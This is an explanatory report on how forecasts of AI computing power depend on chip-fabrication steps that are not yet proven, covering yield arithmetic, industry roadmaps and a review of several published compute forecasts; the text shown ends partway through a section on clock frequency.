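# The reliability of AI compute forecasts that depend on unproven chip-manufacturing steps

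## What does a forecast of AI computing power assume about chipmaking?

Forecasts of AI computing power estimate how much arithmetic AI chips will be able to do by a given year, either worldwide or in the largest single cluster. Policymakers and AI developers use them to anticipate how big future models can get and how much money and electricity they will take. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP (one addition or multiplication). Forecasters usually extend a past growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, extends observed trends to 2030 and projects a leading AI supercomputer with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power draw of 9 gigawatts.

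That projection names no chipmaking technology, but dividing its totals by two million chips gives $100,000 of hardware and 4,500 watts per chip. A single AI chip today draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI. Even if half of the 4,500 watts goes to cooling, networking and the rest of the building, the 2030 chip would draw more than twice as much power as today's. Making millions of these chips at a price buyers will pay depends on fabrication steps, which are particular ways of printing patterns, building transistors or joining pieces of silicon. If some of those steps have never run in mass production, the forecast assumes that they will.

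### One chip, from wafer to package

Nvidia, for example, designed the H100, its flagship chip of 2022, but TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, manufactures it. Grunewald and Phenicie write in *How AI Chips Are Made* that design alone takes a year or longer. Designers follow the factory's rules for one particular manufacturing process from the start, so if that process is delayed, the chip is either delayed too or needs a lot of redesign.

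Fabrication begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a stencil called a photomask, develop the pattern and etch away whatever is uncovered, then repeat these steps for the next layer. Finer printing fits more transistors into the same area. For example, IEEE Spectrum reports that Nvidia's Ampere processor has 54 billion transistors and its successor Hopper, the processor inside the H100, has 80 billion on essentially the same area of silicon, because TSMC's process had become denser. Both processors are about as large as chipmaking tools allow, so Nvidia could not have added that many transistors by making the chip bigger.

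Printing also accounts for much of the cost and production time. When the light is too coarse for a pattern, the factory prints one layer in several passes (multiple patterning), and each pass needs its own mask. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, counted 40 mask layers in designs of the 45/40-nanometre generation and 60 at 14 and 10 nanometres. A Samsung manager expected 80 to 85 at 7 nanometres if the industry had to continue without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. At a day or more per layer, a wafer would then take close to five months to process.

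The factory builds the transistors with the same cycle of depositing, printing and etching, but also shoots other elements into the silicon to change how it conducts. A transistor's shape and materials determine how fast it switches and how much power it wastes. More than a dozen layers of metal wiring above the transistors carry the signals and power they need.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own factories and ship it to TSMC. HBM consists of stacked memory chips with vertical connections running through the silicon. It determines how quickly data can reach the processor, which sits idle when it has no data. Epoch AI calls HBM the most expensive component of an AI chip, and perhaps the tightest constraint on production as of late 2025.

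Finally, workers and machines cut the wafer into individual chips, or dies, test them and package the good ones. For the H100, TSMC uses a method called CoWoS, which sets the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a piece of silicon that contains the wiring between them. Packaging used to serve mostly as protection, but it is now also a way around the limit on die size, since CoWoS can join up to six times the largest printable area of processor silicon with a dozen memory stacks. The finished package then goes through a last test at extreme temperatures and voltages. A failure at this stage is expensive because a working processor and working memory can be lost together.

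### Yield

Yield is the share of chips made that work. McKinsey's *Taking the next leap forward in semiconductor yield improvement* splits it into line yield (wafers that the factory does not have to scrap) and die yield (dies that pass testing on the wafer). For a forecaster the useful formula is short:

cost per working die = wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Suppose a new process fits enough extra transistors on each die to make it 50% faster and raises the cost of processing a wafer by a third. The figures in this example are round numbers for illustration.

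| | Old process | New process, early | New process, mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer cost | $18,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Yield | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Working dies | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| Cost per working die | $375 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Performance per die (old = 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost per unit of performance | $375 | $667 | $333 |

The early version of the new process produces faster chips, but it is worse than the old process for anyone buying computing power in bulk. Each unit of performance costs 78% more, and each wafer provides a quarter less total performance. The new process matches the old one on cost per unit of performance only when its yield reaches about 71%. Once it matures, its chips are 50% faster, but performance per dollar of silicon is only 12.5% higher.

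Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. With one defect per ten square centimetres, 87% of 1.4 cm² dies have no defects, compared with only 45% of 8 cm² dies, which are roughly the size of an H100 processor. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off the damaged blocks on a die and selling it with the remaining blocks working. Still, a process that is profitable for phone chips can be a poor one for AI chips at the same defect rate.

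### From the laboratory to volume production

From 1999 the semiconductor trade associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan published a joint fifteen-year plan, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS). The 2009 edition describes the typical stages a new kind of device goes through from research to shipment. The first conference papers on the device appear up to about twelve years before a product, and papers on working circuits up to about five years before. Equipment makers then build an alpha tool, a beta tool and, 12 to 24 months before production, a production tool. On a pilot line, engineers run small numbers of wafers to find out whether the process is repeatable. Customers then test samples and approve shipment, a stage called qualification that takes one to twelve months.

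The ITRS counts a technology as in production only at that point, when output is just beginning to rise. A factory built for 20,000 wafers a month starts at about 20 and takes nine to twelve months to reach full capacity. In the roadmap's example, with 430 small dies on a wafer and a total yield of 70%, output rises from 6,000 chips a month to 6 million. So a forecaster who treats a roadmap's "year of production" as the year chips become plentiful is most of a year early, even if nothing goes wrong.

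The definition of "production" has also changed. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) required 10,000 chips a month from production equipment, with a second company following within three months. The 2009 edition dropped the volume figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, or about 270,000 a month. A process could therefore have met the 2003 definition while making less than 4% as many chips as that one product line needed.

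A step that works in the laboratory can still fail on the way to the factory because of low yield, low throughput or variability. EUV machines could print very fine features years before any factory relied on them, but Semiconductor Engineering reported at the time that they managed about 85 wafers an hour where chipmakers wanted 125, and were available 70% to 80% of the time against a target of at least 90%. Both shortfalls spread the price of a very costly machine over fewer wafers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating Increased Complexity In Advanced Packaging*, an executive at a process-control company describes how a slight temperature gradient or a trace of contamination can push a package's dimensions out of specification. A factory has to pay for every bad sample, whereas a laboratory can discard them and publish the good one.

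A manufacturing step is unproven if it has not yet reached high-volume production, at acceptable yield and cost, for the kind of chip the forecast is about. The kind of chip matters because, as the die-size arithmetic shows, success on small phone processors is good evidence about large AI dies but not proof. "Unproven" covers everything from a single working device in a university to a pilot line a few months from qualification, so INEMI, an electronics-industry consortium, grades technologies on standard scales of technology and manufacturing readiness.

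### What a node name tells a forecaster

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing as a node, such as "7 nm", "3 nm" or "18A". *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, explains that the number once came from two real dimensions, the length of the transistor's gate and half the spacing of its metal wires, which were nearly equal until the mid-1990s. The two dimensions then diverged. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, and when Intel moved to fin-shaped transistors at "22 nm" in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long and the half-spacing was 40 nm. By 2009 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) had stopped using the term "node" to avoid adding to the confusion.

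Node names also differ between companies. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* notes that Intel's "10 nm" corresponds in density to the "7 nm" of TSMC and Samsung. A forecast that depends on "2 nm by 2026" therefore leaves its actual requirements unspecified. The useful quantities are transistors per square millimetre, speed at a given power, and cost per working die, because a company can deliver a process called "2 nm" on time and still miss the target for any of them.

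### Where a new step enters the sum

Total compute over a period is a product of four factors:

total compute = number of chips × performance per chip × time × share of peak speed achieved

number of chips = spending ÷ price per chip

In round numbers, $3.4 billion buys 100,000 chips at the H100's launch price of $34,000. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs for 100 days at 40% of that peak, the total is about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

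New fabrication steps can raise performance per chip through denser printing, better transistors and larger packages, but they are not the only source of improvement. Epoch AI lists chip architecture, transistor density and lower-precision arithmetic as the main recent sources. Number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left to shrink further. A forecast that extends a trend including those gains therefore assumes that design and fabrication will make up for their loss.

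A new manufacturing step affects the forecast number of chips through their price, which depends partly on yield and wafer cost. Price follows these only loosely, because Nvidia's margins are high and the company could in principle absorb a disappointing yield or keep the gains from a good one. Price and performance also move together, so it is often easier to combine them into price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 has about 5.5 times the price of its 2016 P100 in constant dollars and roughly 200 times the performance, which gives it about 37 times the performance per dollar.

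Dividing spending by chip price can overestimate the number of chips for two reasons. First, Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* warns that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, clusters and buildings, so dividing a whole data-centre budget by a chip price gives too many chips. Second, the supply of components limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the three principal bottlenecks, all in tight supply since 2023. The number of chips is therefore the smaller of what the budget allows and what the scarcest component allows. A new packaging or memory step can raise or lower the component limit without changing the speed of the processor.

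Manufacturing trouble can reduce the time chips spend working, since a chip that arrives six months late does six months less work before the forecast's end date. The share of peak speed that chips reach depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A forecaster who counts only peak operations would miss most of the benefit of a better memory stack.

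Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer training runs and 27% from better chips. Fabrication probably accounts for more than that 27%, since buyers used more chips partly because chips became cheaper and more plentiful.

### Targets and forecasts

Dates for new fabrication steps mostly come from roadmaps, where a date can be either a forecast of what is likely or a target for everyone to aim for, so that the makers of light sources, chemicals, masks and machines are all ready in the same year. Suppliers have to deliver early tools two to three years before first production, so they need a date to work to long before anybody knows whether it is realistic.

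The 2009 edition of the ITRS describes the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. In *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap* (2005), Alan Allan of Intel wrote that the top-level numbers rest partly on the economic strategy of keeping up the historical pace, and serve as a "top-down business incentive" against the tendency of the technical working groups to be conservative. Countering the caution of the experts closest to the work is a sensible way to set targets, but it makes the numbers a poor source of unbiased estimates.

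The roadmap used colour to warn readers which values might not be achievable. White cells meant that manufacturable solutions existed, yellow that solutions were known but needed development, and red that no solution was known. Engineers called the red region the "red brick wall", and the 2009 text says that red numbers are warnings and that it would be a serious mistake to treat them as "on the road to sure implementation". The colour did not distinguish red values that would be reached late from those that would never be reached. Once somebody copies the numbers into a spreadsheet, the colours are lost, and readers can no longer see that a value for 2020 had no known manufacturing solution while one for 2010 did.

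Readers had other reasons to confuse the roadmap's targets with forecasts. Its tables pair a year with a quantity, as a forecast would. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) opens by saying that it "predicts the main trends" in the industry. NIST's *PML Leadership Prominent Throughout Newly Released ITRS* (2014), a notice from the US standards institute, says that manufacturers set up their roadmap to forecast gaps in manufacturing technology and potential solutions to them, and a reader can easily miss the word "potential". Setting a target can also make it more likely to be met, since companies measured themselves against the roadmap and spent money to meet it. The 2009 edition accepts that its targets are a reasonable guide for forecasting where manufacturing solutions or workable substitutes are already known.

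That condition excludes most unproven steps. A single company's roadmap needs at least as much care, because the company has to announce dates before it can be sure of meeting them. It also has to win customers, and a lithography expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering says customers must know which printing method they are designing for two or perhaps three years before manufacturing.

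## Which AI compute forecasts depend on new fabrication steps, and by how much?

Almost every forecast of AI computing power more than a few years ahead depends on new fabrication steps, but very few forecasters name one. The degree of dependence varies with the forecast's horizon and how much of the growth comes from better chips. Making more of the same chip requires more factories, machines and money, but no new fabrication steps.

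### More chips or better chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* splits past growth into growth in the number of chips and growth in the performance of each chip. The performance of the ten leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year. Both the number of chips in the leading machines and the performance per chip grew 1.6 times a year, so better chips accounted for half of the growth. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by 1.28 times a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.38 times in 16-bit, but the owners of the largest machines mostly buy the best chips available.

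Better hardware accounts for a smaller share of the growth in training compute than of the growth in supercomputer performance. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that most of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 came from running more chips in parallel, and that better hardware contributed less than longer runs. This fits the split that Grunewald and Phenicie cite, with 40% from more chips and 27% from better chips. The difference from the supercomputer figures is smaller than it seems, because longer runs increase training compute but not a supercomputer's speed. Excluding longer runs, the split between more chips and better chips is roughly 60 to 40.

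The split also depends on what counts as a chip. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the H100 at 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and its successor, Blackwell, at 2.5 × 10^15. But a Blackwell package holds two dies, so the gain per die is only 25% in about two years. The rest comes from packaging twice as much silicon together, not from better transistors. A forecaster who counts the whole 2.5-fold gain as "better chips", and then investigates whether the next transistor will be on time, overlooks the packaging step that produced most of the gain.

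### Forecasts from 2020 to 2024

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when AI might transform the economy, which included a projection of the price of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), she expected smaller transistors, more specialised hardware and greater economic efficiency to lower the price by about six orders of magnitude from its 2020 level before it levelled off.

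Nobody has come near that limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts the average improvement in GPU performance per dollar at 1.3 times a year. At that rate, performance per dollar rises about fivefold in six years, which is less than one of Cotra's six orders of magnitude, and the full millionfold improvement takes more than fifty years. Over that period, a two-year delay in one step hardly matters. The forecast depends on engineers finding new steps for decades, most of which nobody has yet proposed, and six years of data provide little evidence about whether they will.

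In "Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress" (2021), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued, according to Epoch AI, that the industry could probably still increase transistor density 20- to 100-fold. The position within that range depended on 3D integration, meaning stacks of dies that work together without losing too much to wiring and power. This unproven step could therefore change the forecast by up to a factor of five.

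About four years later, Veedrac graded the forecast claim by claim. The densest chips on sale had become only about 35% denser, which on a logarithmic scale is a tenth of the way to a 20-fold improvement. On-chip memory had improved less. After a long gap, TSMC and Intel each claimed a gain of just under 20% for their next processes. The industry's roadmap had moved one wiring dimension from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac considered 3D stacking still too speculative to grade.

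AI chips still became much faster over the same years, because designers filled them with circuits specialised for AI arithmetic and moved to narrower number formats. These gains were so large that Veedrac could no longer distinguish the contribution of transistor density. The episode is therefore hard to use as evidence for either side, since density improved later than claimed but AI hardware did very well.

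In 2021, several new kinds of memory that keep their data without power looked promising. By the time of Veedrac's review, little was being heard about them, particularly after 3D XPoint, the best known, was discontinued. Veedrac concluded that novel nanotechnologies have a very low base rate of success, and admitted that the 2021 forecast had allowed for this, but not enough, and had overestimated the value of having ten candidate solutions to one problem. For example, if each of ten independent candidates has a 2% chance of reaching the market, the chance that at least one does is only 18%. The solution that did reach the market was usually the most ordinary one, such as larger stacks of the memory that chipmakers already used.

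#### A date for the end of progress

Epoch AI's own 2022 model tried to work out when GPUs would stop improving. Its researchers took 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, started from 21 possible explanatory features, and found that two were enough to explain almost all of the progress: the number of cores, which are the units that do arithmetic in parallel, and the process size, which is the node name in nanometres. In simplified form:

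log(performance) = a + b × log(number of cores) + c × log(process size)

Each feature follows its historical exponential trend until it reaches a limit. The model uses a range of possible limits for process size, with a hard floor at about 0.7 nm, roughly the size of one silicon atom, and most of the probability below 3 nm. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each one, until the cores become too small to perform well. The median date is 2030 for reaching the limit on transistor size and 2033 for reaching the limit on core size. In the model, progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second.

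Even this forecast assumes that transistors will keep shrinking until about 2030 at the pace of the previous fifteen years, so every new fabrication step before then has to arrive roughly on time. It also excludes 3D designs, which would carry performance past the plateau if they succeeded. The researchers list both assumptions among the model's limitations.

The use of process size is a weaker point. Node names no longer measure any dimension, so giving them a physical limit is odd. Epoch AI defends the choice by arguing that process size and the transistor's smallest dimension shrank together in the past, but it also says it had very few data points for GPUs with fin-shaped transistors, where the names had drifted furthest from actual dimensions.

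The period in which the model predicts a plateau is only now beginning, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Whether the forecast is right may not matter much for AI, because its performance figure excludes tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. With them, an H100 already reaches about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit formats. AI chips could keep getting better at AI work even if the model's performance figure plateaued.

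#### Two scenarios and a memory limit

In 2023 the magazine Asterisk published an essay on what would happen to AI if Moore's law ended. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) In one scenario, which explicitly depends on 3D architectures, the peak speed of a GPU grows by five orders of magnitude by 2040. In the other, progress stops in 2030 after two orders of magnitude. Assuming that these unproven steps work therefore raises the 2040 forecast by a factor of a thousand but barely changes the 2030 forecast.

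The essay also gave a much lower limit, based on memory bandwidth. Peak memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in twenty years, while processor speed had grown 90,000-fold. If memory bandwidth kept growing at that pace and developers accepted data transfers up to twice as long as at the time, compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The essay discussed HBM as a way to raise this limit, but predicted that its price and the heat in tall stacks would make faster progress difficult.

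That forecast was too pessimistic because the forecaster underestimated a fabrication step that was already in production. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether remote data centres could drive cars, lists a memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's H100 and 8,000 for its newest Blackwell chips. Bandwidth therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 in one generation, compared with about 1.5 under the old trend.

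#### From physical limits to factory capacity

Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI published "Can AI scaling continue through 2030?" (2024), which examined whether limits on power, chips, data or latency would stop that growth before the end of the decade. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint and chip production the second.

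Epoch AI based its chip estimate on manufacturing capacity. TSMC was expanding CoWoS packaging from about 14,000–15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to a projected 33,000–35,000 by the end of 2024, and the HBM makers had sold nearly everything they could make until 2026. Epoch AI used figures like these to project that GPU production would grow 30% to 100% a year. In the median case, developers could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Most of this growth required TSMC and the memory makers to add capacity for processes they already used.

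The evidence so far supports the choice of bottlenecks. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the footprint of AI video, cites evidence that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of advanced packaging and HBM but only about 12% of advanced logic production.

An "H100-equivalent" measures performance, however, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, and the 100 million figure depends partly on better chips. The power estimate shows more clearly how much the forecast depends on them. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient by 2030, based on the past trend of 1.28 times a year. It expected 8-bit arithmetic to reduce the power needed by another factor of 2, and longer runs by a factor of 3. Together these reduce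 the power needed from 5,000 times that of the Llama run to about 200 times, or 6 gigawatts.

Without the factor of 4 from more efficient chips, the same run would need about 24 gigawatts. Epoch AI's central estimate of the most power a single US company could gather across several sites was about 8 gigawatts, with a range of 2 to 45. That would be enough for a third of the planned run. So the headline result depends on a trend in chip efficiency, and the researchers did not say which fabrication steps would continue it. Better chip design could supply some of the factor of 4, but probably not all of it for six years.

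### Current forecasts for 2030 and beyond

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* addresses many of the same questions with newer data. It forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, and that the total capacity of installed AI chips will keep growing 2.3-fold each year. Training compute can grow faster than this installed capacity because a single frontier run uses only about 2.5% of it.

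At the forecast rate of 2.3 times a year, installed capacity grows 64-fold in five years. If performance per dollar stopped improving but buyers still spent the same amounts as in the forecast, capacity would grow about 17-fold. All the new fabrication steps and chip design improvements of those five years therefore contribute a combined factor of just under four, or about nineteen months of growth at the forecast rate. Any single step contributes only part of that, as long as the spending arrives and the factories can make the chips.

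Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50-fold improvement in chips, enough for about fifteen years of progress at 1.3 times a year. That figure describes what physics allows, not whether anyone can manufacture such chips at a good yield. The report adds that progress could slow sooner, as it did for ordinary processors when Dennard scaling (the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less power) ended. It found no sign of a slowdown, citing Nvidia's B100, which offered 1.7 times the performance of the H100 at a fairly similar price. But the B100 is a Blackwell chip, so it is better evidence about packaging than about the next generation of transistors.

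*Trends in AI Supercomputers* relies more heavily on chips getting faster. If chip performance grows 1.6 times a year, each of the two million chips in its projected machine for 2030 would be about ten times as fast as a chip from five years earlier. If the chips in the largest machines improved only as quickly as AI chips in general, at 1.38 times a year, they would become five times as fast, and matching the projected machine's performance would take 4.2 million of them. That many chips would be hard to supply because packaging and memory are already scarce.

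The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts, states that compute per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing. The panel relies on published analyses of production capacity, investment and technological progress rather than its own model, so its claim should not count as separate confirmation of those analyses. The claim is also fairly weak because it excludes only "fundamental" bottlenecks. A process that arrives eighteen months late with a poor yield would not be a fundamental bottleneck, but it would be a serious problem for a forecast tied to a specific date.

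*Can the Cloud Drive?* assumes a slowdown from the start. It calculates that compute per GPU grew about 64% a year from the A100 of 2020 to the B300 of 2025, then lets the growth rate fall "as semiconductor scaling matures". The resulting forecast is a GPU about 7 times as fast as the B300 in 2030 and 56 times as fast in 2040. Continued growth of 64% a year would give about 12 times in 2030 and nearly 1,700 times in 2040. The assumption about manufacturing therefore lowers the estimate by about 40% for 2030 and 97% for 2040.

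### What happens when spending stops growing?

The case for ignoring individual fabrication steps is that spending drives most of the growth in compute. According to Nesov's figures in *Slowdown After 2028*, the cost of a frontier training system was growing about 2.35 times a year and price-performance about 1.4 times, so compute grew 3.3 times a year. If one important step is late and price-performance improves by only 1.2 times a year for two years, compute ends up 27% below the forecast. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, that is a delay of three months, far smaller than the other errors in any such forecast.

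However, even if spending is growing quickly, buyers can't get more chips by spending more when a new packaging or memory step is late and the older version of that step is already running at full capacity. Until somebody builds and equips another plant, some buyers will just pay more for the same chips. Steps that limit the number of chips therefore deserve more attention than steps that make each chip faster, at least until 2030.

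The larger objection is that spending cannot grow this fast for long. Nesov starts with the roughly 24,000 A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022. The leading systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. For 2026 he expected 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion. That system would have 160 times the raw compute of the 2022 one, an increase of 3.55 times a year. On the same path, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure just about plausible, but the 2030 figure implausible unless AI has become far more capable by then.

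Once funding stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, which improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Between 2022 and 2028, the largest systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful. Another increase of that size would take 22 years at the slower rate, until about 2050. At this rate, the late step from the earlier example would cause a delay of eleven months instead of three.

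The date also depends heavily on how fast price-performance improves. If it improved 1.3 times a year after 2028, the second factor of 2,000 would arrive in about 2057, and at 1.2 times a year, in about 2070. Assuming 1.4 times a year for 22 years is a large assumption about chipmaking, and Nesov treats it as a trend to start from rather than something he can derive. His limit on spending is even less certain, because it is a judgement about what investors will do.

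Epoch AI suggests that spending might slow before investors reach any such limit, because larger projects take longer. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes around half a year, building a data centre one to two years, making a major upgrade to an existing chip factory about two years, and building a new leading-edge factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished product. Investors want to see what the last project earned before they pay for a bigger one, so each wait is longer. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

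That forecast assumes more factories of an existing kind and no new fabrication steps, but it still brings forward the date when new steps begin to matter. Spending that rises from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year on average. If price-performance still improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the same late step would delay compute by about five months. New factories also tend to be built for new processes, so lead times would be longer if a process had trouble. Epoch AI stops counting lead time somewhere between the first chips, when yields may be terrible, and full production, so it leaves out some of that trouble.

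#### The debate on LessWrong

Several readers of *Slowdown After 2028* thought Nesov's predicted slowdown was too steep. One of them calculated growth from the supply side by multiplying the annual growth in performance per square millimetre of silicon (1.35 times), the total area of AI chips produced (1.65 times) and the share of those chips used in one training run (1.5 times). This gives about 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's figure. Much of this growth cannot last. The share of chips in one run cannot grow forever, and AI chips took only 5% to 10% of TSMC's leading-edge production, so their total area could grow quickly for a while by taking over existing capacity. For later years, this reader expected growth of 1.3 times a year from production and 1.2 times from better hardware, which multiply to 1.56 times a year.

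Over two decades, the difference between growing 1.4 times and 1.56 times a year compounds to a factor of about nine. Profit could explain part of the gap. If demand weakened, Nvidia would have to cut its prices, and compute would become cheaper without any progress in manufacturing. Nesov replied that profits make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them all would be a one-time change that saved fewer than three of the 22 years. He also doubted that silicon would get cheaper per unit area, since wafers are becoming more complicated to make. He eventually allowed for investment growing 1.1 times a year, which gave overall growth of about 1.55 times a year and brought the date forward from 2050 to about 2045.

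Another participant objected that hardware improvement could nearly stop if spending on AI chips stops growing, which would remove the 1.4 on which both calculations rely. Transistor density has kept improving only because the industry has spent exponentially more on research, and chip companies fund that research from their sales. Nesov answered that semiconductor research takes many years to produce results, so the industry would still benefit in the 2030s from research funded during the 2020s boom. Sales of phones and other products might also continue to fund some of the research.

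Nobody in the exchange had data that could settle this question. It is probably the most important one still open for forecasts beyond 2030, because the answer determines whether new fabrication steps keep arriving after AI developers stop increasing their budgets, when the forecasts depend on them most.

The same discussion produced a rare estimate tied to particular machines. One participant expected growth in transistor density to slow from about 1.25 times a year to between 1.1 and 1.2 times a year through 2045 on the conventional route. That route uses High-NA EUV, a version of EUV lithography with wider-angle optics that print finer patterns in one exposure, and then a planned successor called Hyper-NA. Chipmakers can check an estimate tied to machines against events within a few years, which they can't do with a growth rate alone.

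The table lists the manufacturing assumptions behind each forecast. "Stated" means that the forecasters wrote the assumption down, not that it is likely to hold.

| Forecast | Horizon | Assumption about fabrication | Stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Until compute is about a million times cheaper than in 2020 | Decades of smaller transistors and more specialised chips | Sources of improvement yes, individual steps no |
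| Veedrac (2021) | No fixed date | Further shrinking, and 3D integration for the top of the range | Yes |
| Epoch AI, GPU model (2022) | Plateau in 2027–2035 | Shrinking at the old pace until the physical limit, with no 3D designs | Yes |
| Asterisk (2023) | 2040 | 3D architectures in the high scenario, none in the low one | Yes |
| Epoch AI, limits to scaling (2024) | 2030 | More packaging and HBM capacity, and chips 4 times as energy-efficient | Capacity and trend yes, steps behind the efficiency no |
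| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) | 2030 | Chips that improve 1.6 times a year | Trend yes, steps no |
| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) | 2030 | More chips, with continued gains in performance | Risk of a slowdown yes, steps no |
| Epoch AI, lead times (2025) | 2035 | More factories, no new step | Building times yes, trouble with a new process no |
| *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) | 2050 | Price-performance that improves 1.4 times a year for 22 years | Rate yes, steps no |
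| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Around 2030 | No fundamental bottleneck in chip manufacturing | Yes, in general terms |
| *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) | 2040 | Continued but slowing gains per GPU | Slowdown yes, steps no |

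## How accurate have the chip industry's roadmaps been?

The chip industry's roadmaps are far more specific than most of the forecasts in that table. They list values by year for wire spacing, clock frequency and many other quantities, and enough of those years have passed to check them. The predictions for wire spacing were accurate, in one case fifteen years ahead, but those for clock frequency and transistor gate length were much too optimistic.

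### How the industry made its roadmaps

The ITRS grew out of a US roadmap that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, organised in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Full editions of the ITRS appeared every two years, with updates in between. According to the ITRS, 839 experts volunteered for the 2001 edition. Just over half came from chipmakers and most of the others from suppliers, universities and research institutes. They worked in twelve groups, covering subjects such as lithography, packaging and testing.

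A central committee set the top-level dimensions for each year, and each group tied its own requirements to one of them. If the committee moved a gate length forward by a year, the requirements tied to it also moved forward in the first draft of the next edition. This kept the chapters consistent, but the date for an etching requirement, for example, could change before any etching expert had a new reason to think the new date was realistic.

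The roadmap used red cells to mark targets with no known solution, and in most cases these began within five years of publication. The 1999 edition warned that a "red brick wall" at 100 nm could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition changed that date to 2003. Even a medium-term forecast based on the roadmap therefore relied on solutions nobody had yet found.

The 2015 edition was the last ITRS. The engineers' association IEEE publishes its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), and IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page lists a 2025 update as the latest. *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020) describes how 26 specialists produced the lithography chapter. Another team gave them the dimensions that future chips would need, and they voted on which printing methods could deliver those dimensions, when, and with what difficulties.

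The lithography team based its colours on what EUV machines could print. White meant that a value needed one exposure, and yellow meant that it needed two. The team explained that combining two exposures was "a question of cost, not feasibility". The colours therefore don't show cost, which matters to a compute forecaster because a factory may be able to print a yellow value only at a price that no buyer of AI chips would pay.

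### Clock frequency

A processor's clock frequency is the number of cycles it runs through per second. In each cycle a signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates, so

clock frequency = 1 ÷ (number of gates in the chain × delay of one gate)

Until 2000, the ITRS assumed that clock frequency would double with each generation of chips. Faster transistors provided a factor of about 1.4, and designers provided another 1.4 by reducing the number of logic gates a signal passes through in each clock cycle. By 2001, the ITRS projected that designers would run out of ways to reduce that number, leaving faster transistors as the main source of growth.

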